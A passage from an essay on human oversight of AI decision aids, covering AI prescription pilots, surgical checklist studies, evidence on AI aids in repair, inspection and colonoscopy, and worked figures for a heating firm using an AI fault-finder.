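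In an earlier pilot, Utah let an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions from January 2026. Physicians were to review the first 250 patients as they came in and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce defended the safeguards but promised, in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), to involve the board more in vetting future pilots. Nolla did work with the board before its launch. However, a state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones, and the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the acne system is a medical device that needed federal approval.

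Aviation could follow the same steps, but its conditions differ from those of acne treatment. Acne is common and rarely dangerous, and a bad prescription becomes apparent within weeks. An airline could monitor an engine-failure adviser for thousands of flights without an engine failing. For rare emergencies, the early stages would have to take place in simulators, or with the aid's output hidden from the crew while engineers compare its diagnoses with the crew's findings and the recorder data. EASA's proposal encourages "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), and staged release is likely to work best in those areas.

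### Too strict, or strict about the wrong thing?

One complaint about all these requirements is that they keep out aids that would save lives. A regulator who approves a bad aid may have to explain a crash, but nobody holds an inquiry into an accident that a delayed aid would have prevented. The knee-scan study illustrates this, since the AI misled some clinicians but still removed most of the mistakes. The EU's own postponement also gives the complaint some support. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements apply. Without it, even a conscientious company would have faced a deadline with no agreed way to meet it.

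It is harder to name a good aid that the rules have blocked. Article 14 does not apply yet, and American plants adopted AI assistants within months where the tools stayed out of operations. Some of the resistance also comes from professionals themselves. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* describes an EASA survey in which about two-thirds of aviation professionals had reservations about AI, although rejecting just one proposed use was enough to be counted as having reservations.

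The opposite complaint seems to me, on the evidence, the stronger one.

Laws require human oversight without requiring proof that it works. In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what those policies require. Article 14 has a similar gap. A maker can supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without knowing how often a tired operator would reject a wrong diagnosis. If the operator then accepts one, the record will show that a human was in charge. For this reason, Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with those who design, make and deploy the technology.

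Aviation and nuclear power are better placed than most industries to close the gap, because their regulators already expect new cockpits and control rooms to go through trials with real crews. The NRC's guidance on control room design calls for crews to work through realistic scenarios in a simulator before a new design goes into service. For an AI adviser, some scenarios would have to include wrong advice, and others a fault that the aid fails to mention. Testing twenty crews on five wrong diagnoses each would give 100 results. That is too few to measure a rare failure, but plenty to distinguish an aid whose mistakes crews catch nine times in ten from one whose mistakes they catch half the time. The regulator would still have to decide what catch rate is good enough, and compare the crews' performance with and without the aid.

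## Which lessons carry over to less regulated trades?

A heating firm can buy an AI fault-finder for its technicians without first testing it on twenty crews in a simulator. In most places no regulator has to approve such a tool, and the firm has no simulator and few written procedures. It could still borrow from aviation, nuclear power and rail, but those industries' checklists and aids depend on other arrangements that took decades to build.

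### What a small firm lacks

| Arrangement | Aviation, nuclear power and rail | Small repair firm or building site |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Staff qualify on set tasks and requalify regularly | Depends on trade and country, and may cover only one hazard |
| Practice | Simulators for rare emergencies | Workers meet rare faults only on the job |
| Incident reporting | Recorders, reports of near misses, investigations | Complaints, return visits and serious accidents |
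| Upkeep of procedures | Specialists revise them | Manufacturers' manuals for dozens of models |
| Second person | Co-pilot, shift supervisor or signaller | Often nobody |

Less regulated trades usually still have some regulation. In Britain, for example, a business that repairs home gas boilers must be on the Gas Safe Register. But registration is about working safely with gas, and an engineer can do that without being able to find an intermittent fault in a circuit board.

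The arrangements in the table also support one another. An airline learns from observers and recorders which checklist items crews skip, specialists change the checklist, and crews practise the new version in a simulator. A heating firm that hired someone to write procedures would have much less evidence to work from. When a technician replaces a pump that was working, the boiler may still run for another week, and the customer may then call a different firm. In that case the technician never learns that the diagnosis was wrong, so he doesn't get the prompt feedback that Klein and Kahneman think people need for their intuitions to be trustworthy.

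In the opening chapter of Le Coze and Journé's book, Le Coze contrasts aviation with construction. Central rules work in aviation because the industry spends heavily on engineering, design and training, so the rules fit the risks and people have what they need to follow them. Leaving decisions to workers isn't a cheap alternative, for the reason Grote gives. Le Coze says construction has a very different business model, so it cannot combine rules and autonomy in the same way.

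He does not go into detail, but the difference is easy to see on a building site. The main contractor hires subcontractors, who may hire others, and the people on site change from month to month. An airline can spread the work of writing a good checklist over thousands of nearly identical flights, while a site might use one for six weeks and never build the same thing again.

### The checklist in the operating theatre

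Surgery has tested a borrowed procedure more thoroughly than any other occupation, but it is a fairly easy case for transfer because it resembles aviation. Houvet (2025), a French hand surgeon, points out in *Erreur, biais cognitifs, effet tunnel et travail d'équipe en chirurgie*, an article on what surgery can learn from aviation, that both cockpits and operating theatres require people from different professions to coordinate under time pressure, with a great deal of information to take in and lives at risk. Surgeons also hold licences, and hospitals record deaths.

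The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. They check who the patient is, where to operate, and whether the patient has allergies or needs antibiotics. At the end, they check that all the sponges and needles are accounted for. They also introduce themselves by name and role.

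Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The hospitals put a lot of work into introducing the checklist. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each hospital where its existing practice fell short, and the hospital then adapted the checklist to its routine and trained its staff. The researchers also visited every site.

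At one hospital, it is fairly clear how the checklist could have helped. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. For 94% of patients, its staff already carried out all six safety measures that the researchers tracked. That share barely changed, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork might explain the improvement, but so might staff taking more care because they knew they were in a study. The study had no comparison hospitals without the checklist.

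### No clear gain in Ontario

In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

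The result for deaths does not rule out a worthwhile benefit. The data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, but not with the near halving that Haynes and colleagues found. For complications, the data are compatible with a fall of at most about 10% in the odds.

Part of the difference comes from the mix of patients. Six in ten of the Ontario operations were day cases and one in five was eye surgery, so there was less harm to prevent. That can't be the whole explanation, because deaths did not fall significantly among emergency patients or those who stayed in hospital either. The complication counts also came from administrative records, which miss some complications.

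Hospitals may also have recorded the checklist more reliably than they used it. After June 2010, they never reported compliance below 98%. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists, 17 of them in Ontario, for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Most said that teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it wasn't. An Ontario surgeon said that "nurses are biased to mark it complete" because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Nearly all the Ontario hospitals ran some kind of educational programme, but the province did not require them to train teams together, and some of the staff interviewed had learned about the checklist from a memo.

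Only about one in eighteen of the people invited gave an interview, so those with complaints may be overrepresented. Video evidence supports their complaints, though. For *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) watched recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen theatre. The medical records showed that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the videos showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time, so they missed silent checks. But saying the items aloud is much of the checklist's purpose, and the staff knew they were being filmed.

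### Does preparation make the difference?

Hospitals that prepared their teams have generally reported better results. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties introduced the checklist one after another in random order, with lectures and information for staff. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The 11.5% figure excludes operations in which staff skipped part of the checklist, but with those included, the fall was still 7.5 percentage points. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be chance. With only five specialties to randomise, the share of orthopaedic operations rose from 33% to 55%, so the results depend partly on statistical adjustment.

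In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary twelve-step programme in which they adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale and coached teams in using it. Between 2010 and 2013, their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84%, while the rate in the state's other 44 hospitals rose from 3.5% to 3.71%, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. The 14 hospitals chose to join the programme and completed it, so they may have been improving in other ways too. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* cites a study in which Scottish surgical deaths fell by 36.6% in relative terms, but the checklist was one part of a national safety programme, so its effect is also hard to isolate.

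Studies that link full completion of the checklist to fewer deaths can also be misleading. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete. Teams may well skip items when a patient is bleeding to death. If so, a complete checklist is partly a sign that the operation was going smoothly.

González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and overall confidence in the results was "critically low". The checklist most likely helps when a hospital prepares its teams to use it, though probably by less than the 2009 study suggested. A repair firm that emails its technicians a checklist and counts the completed boxes would be copying what Ontario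 did, with even less support.

### Four kinds of work with AI

AI aids have spread into many occupations with few procedures, and the evidence on them is mixed. In one of the most encouraging studies, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer service agents who answered technical questions by chat for a business software company. Agents with an AI that suggested replies and linked to relevant documents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

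When the AI system was down, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Chat support is a good setting for such learning because the customer usually says within minutes whether the advice worked, and a bad suggestion seldom hurts anyone.

In industrial inspection, the design of an AI aid can greatly affect workers' accuracy. Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at an electronics factory look for defects with an AI. Some saw only its verdict, and others also saw a heat map marking where it had found signs of a defect. Workers with the heat map were 96.3% accurate, with good and defective products weighted equally, compared with 88.6% for those without it. Explanations often make people accept wrong advice, but workers could check this one by looking at the marked spot.

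Much inspection work is broader than the factory task, which was a single judgement about a picture. Cabour's (2023) thesis, *Reconcevoir le travail dans des logiques de collaboration humain-technologie*, followed a project to automate the inspection of parts in aircraft maintenance. Cabour studied how inspectors worked, compared this with what the technology could do, and concluded that the technology alone would not meet the demands of the job. The project then had to redesign the work so that inspectors and machines shared it. This is only one project in a closely regulated industry, but it is a useful warning to firms that know an inspector's task only from the written instructions.

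Evidence from repair work is thinner, and the best trial is old. In the 1990s the US Air Force tested a portable computer that held the maintenance manuals for the F-16 and suggested which test to do next. Technicians with general training found about 69% of faults with paper manuals and 99% with the computer. Avionics specialists, who had trained for much longer, found about 82% with paper and all of them with the computer. So generalists with the computer did better than specialists with paper manuals. But the air force had detailed, up-to-date data on one aircraft, and a heating firm does not have that for forty makes of boiler. The trial also did not test what technicians would do if the computer gave them wrong advice.

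The most worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced the AI to 22.4% in the three months after.

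Losing a fifth of their ability to find growths within three months would be alarming, but the doctors' lower detection rate may have other causes, because the study did not randomly assign them to use AI or not. The centres did about 1,380 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795, so the doctors may have been more hurried. Even with the AI switched on, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients in that period. If the AI helped at all, the rate should have been higher than before, unless the patients or the working conditions had also changed.

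The chat agents seem to have learned from their AI, while the endoscopists may have lost skill. One possible reason is that agents can remember a suggested reply and use it again, but a box around a growth teaches a doctor very little and may encourage waiting for the next box. If so, a fault-finder that only names a part to replace would also teach its users little and might encourage them to wait for the next answer. They would learn more if it explained which reading points to that part and which test would confirm it.

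### An invented example: 1,000 heating calls

Suppose a heating technician uses an AI fault-finder on 1,000 calls (all figures here are invented). The AI's diagnosis is right on 900 calls and wrong on 100. Working alone, the technician would get 85% of the 900 right and half of the other 100, which are harder. He accepts the AI's advice 95% of the time when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. When he rejects the advice, he is as accurate as he would be alone.

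On the 900 calls where the AI is right, he accepts its answer 855 times. He rejects it the other 45 times but still gets about 38 of those right himself. On the 100 calls where the AI is wrong, he rejects its advice 40 times and gets 20 of those right.

| Calls | Number | Right without the aid | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 765 | about 893 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 50 | 20 |
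| All | 1,000 | 815 | about 913 |

The aid prevents about 98 wrong diagnoses overall, but where the AI is wrong, he gets 30 more calls wrong than he would alone. The firm can't see these extra errors in its average. Even if he accepted every piece of wrong advice, he would still get about 893 calls right, compared with 815 without the aid.

Whether the aid is worth using depends on which faults are among the 100. If they are mostly noisy radiators and badly set thermostats, the firm pays for some extra return visits, but the aid's benefits are much larger. But suppose ten of them are blocked flues that could fill a house with carbon monoxide. The technician would find five of these alone and two with the aid. With the aid, he therefore misses three more flues but gets about 101 more of the other calls right. If the firm considers a missed flue more than about 34 times as bad as an ordinary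 wrong diagnosis, the aid does more harm than good.

The technician's own skill with the faults the AI gets wrong also matters. If he would get 90 of those 100 calls right without the aid, perhaps because they involve an old local make of boiler he knows well, the aid would bring him down to 36.

A loss of skill would be just as hard to see. Suppose regular use of the aid reduces his own accuracy by a fifth, roughly the relative fall in the Polish study. With the aid, he would still get about 902 calls right, only 11 fewer than before. Without it, such as in a cellar with no signal, he would get 652 in every 1,000 calls right instead of 815.

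### When the AI doesn't know

In the example the AI always gives a diagnosis, but an aid can also say that it doesn't know. Current models differ widely in how readily they do this. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures it with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

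These are not overall error rates, since a model that knows more has fewer questions left to guess on. But they show how much guessing could matter to the technician. Suppose, again as an invented case, that an AI guessed on 59% of the 100 calls it can't solve, the highest of these rates, and that he diagnosed the fault himself whenever it declined to answer. He would get about 32 right. At the lowest rate, 4%, he would get about 49 right, almost as many as on his own.

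A firm should measure the rate on its own calls, because boiler faults differ from quiz questions. It should also check how often the AI declines when it would have been right, because an AI that often answers "I don't know" loses some of the gain on the other 900.

### Steps for introducing an aid

Before the firm buys an AI tool, someone from the firm should spend a few days out with the technicians. They might find that a technician usually knows what is wrong within ten minutes and then spends an hour getting the part, so a fault-finding tool would be the wrong purchase. They would also learn which faults the technicians already find hard. This step is plausible but untested. Cabour's project shows what such observation can reveal, and the hospitals in the 2009 study also looked at their own practice first, but nobody has compared firms that did this with firms that didn't.

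The firm should then set a few absolute rules for hazards that a technician can't see, whatever the AI advises. Grote calls these action rules. One might be to measure the carbon monoxide in the flue gas before leaving any gas boiler. If that test caught nine of the ten blocked flues in the example, it would do far better than the technician with or without the aid. The case for this in repair work again rests only on plausibility, although the hospital where wound infections fell after staff began giving antibiotics on time is an encouraging parallel. The list has to stay short, or technicians will start ticking it from memory.

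Next, the technician should record his own diagnosis before he sees the AI's. A few words on a phone are enough. This is the only one of these steps with direct experimental support, but that support comes mostly from laypeople doing simple tasks, so the step is promising but not yet proven for working technicians.

The example suggests how it could help. The technician's own diagnosis would differ from the AI's on at least 185 calls, with only the AI right on 135 and only the technician right on 50. Suppose he accepts the diagnosis when they agree and does one more test when they don't, and that test leads him to the right answer 80% of the time. He would still get 913 calls right in total, but he would get 40 of the 100 hard calls right instead of 20.

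Those disagreements are also worth logging, along with what the fault turned out to be. After 1,000 calls, the firm would have a list of faults its AI handles poorly and a list of faults its technicians need training on. For a small firm, this would be the nearest equivalent to an incident reporting system. Calls where the technician and the AI make the same mistake won't appear in the log as disagreements, so the firm should also add every return visit. This step is plausible but untested, and a manager could easily undermine it by using the log to criticise technicians who overruled the AI. They would soon record whatever the AI said, much as the Canadian nurses ticked the box.

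Finally, technicians should keep diagnosing some faults without help, perhaps on one day every two weeks, and the firm should compare their results over time. This recommendation is also only plausible. The colonoscopy study suggests that skills may fade, but it did not test a remedy, and the chat agents seem to have kept their skills without any special practice. From the comparison, the firm could at least learn which group its technicians resemble. Apprentices probably need more unaided work because they have no earlier skill to rely on.

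A firm can combine these steps with a staged release, starting the aid on faults where a mistake costs only a return visit.

### The case against importing procedures

Many tradespeople would object that this solves a problem they don't have, because a technician who misdiagnoses a dishwasher can come back with another part. Le Coze describes how management standards, audits and outsourcing contracts have multiplied safety paperwork since the 1980s, and how large companies pass it on to small subcontractors. The requirements can be out of proportion to the risk, and coping with them takes up expertise that workers could use on the job. In the same book, Kristine Størkersen and Håkon Fyhn argue that organisations should identify safety tasks that serve no purpose and eventually remove them.

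The example shows that the objection is serious. If each wrong diagnosis leads to a two-hour return visit, preventing 98 of them saves 196 hours. Spending one minute writing down the diagnosis on each of 1,000 calls would take about 17 hours, but a ten-minute form would take 167 hours and use up most of the savings. Technicians would also have good reason to fill in the longer form carelessly, and the firm would then lose the time without getting the information it needs.

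Critics also worry that a technician who learns the trade from a screen may never learn to recognise a failing pump by its sound. In one warehouse, a computer voice tells workers which goods to pick, and a German trade unionist complained that they forget how to calculate and no longer know the products. This is a good reason to keep unaided practice, but a weaker reason to leave everything to craft. Experienced people can be wrong for years without finding out, especially where customers don't call back. In the Air Force trial, even the specialists missed almost one fault in five when they used paper manuals.

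Lightly regulated trades can still be dangerous. More than 700 people died at work in France in 2021, according to Le Coze, and roofers and electricians face dangers that experience cannot remove. A firm that repairs dishwashers may need little more than a rule about isolating the electricity and a log of its disagreements with the AI. A firm that repairs gas boilers also needs a carbon monoxide test on every call, even when the technician and the AI agree that the flue is fine.
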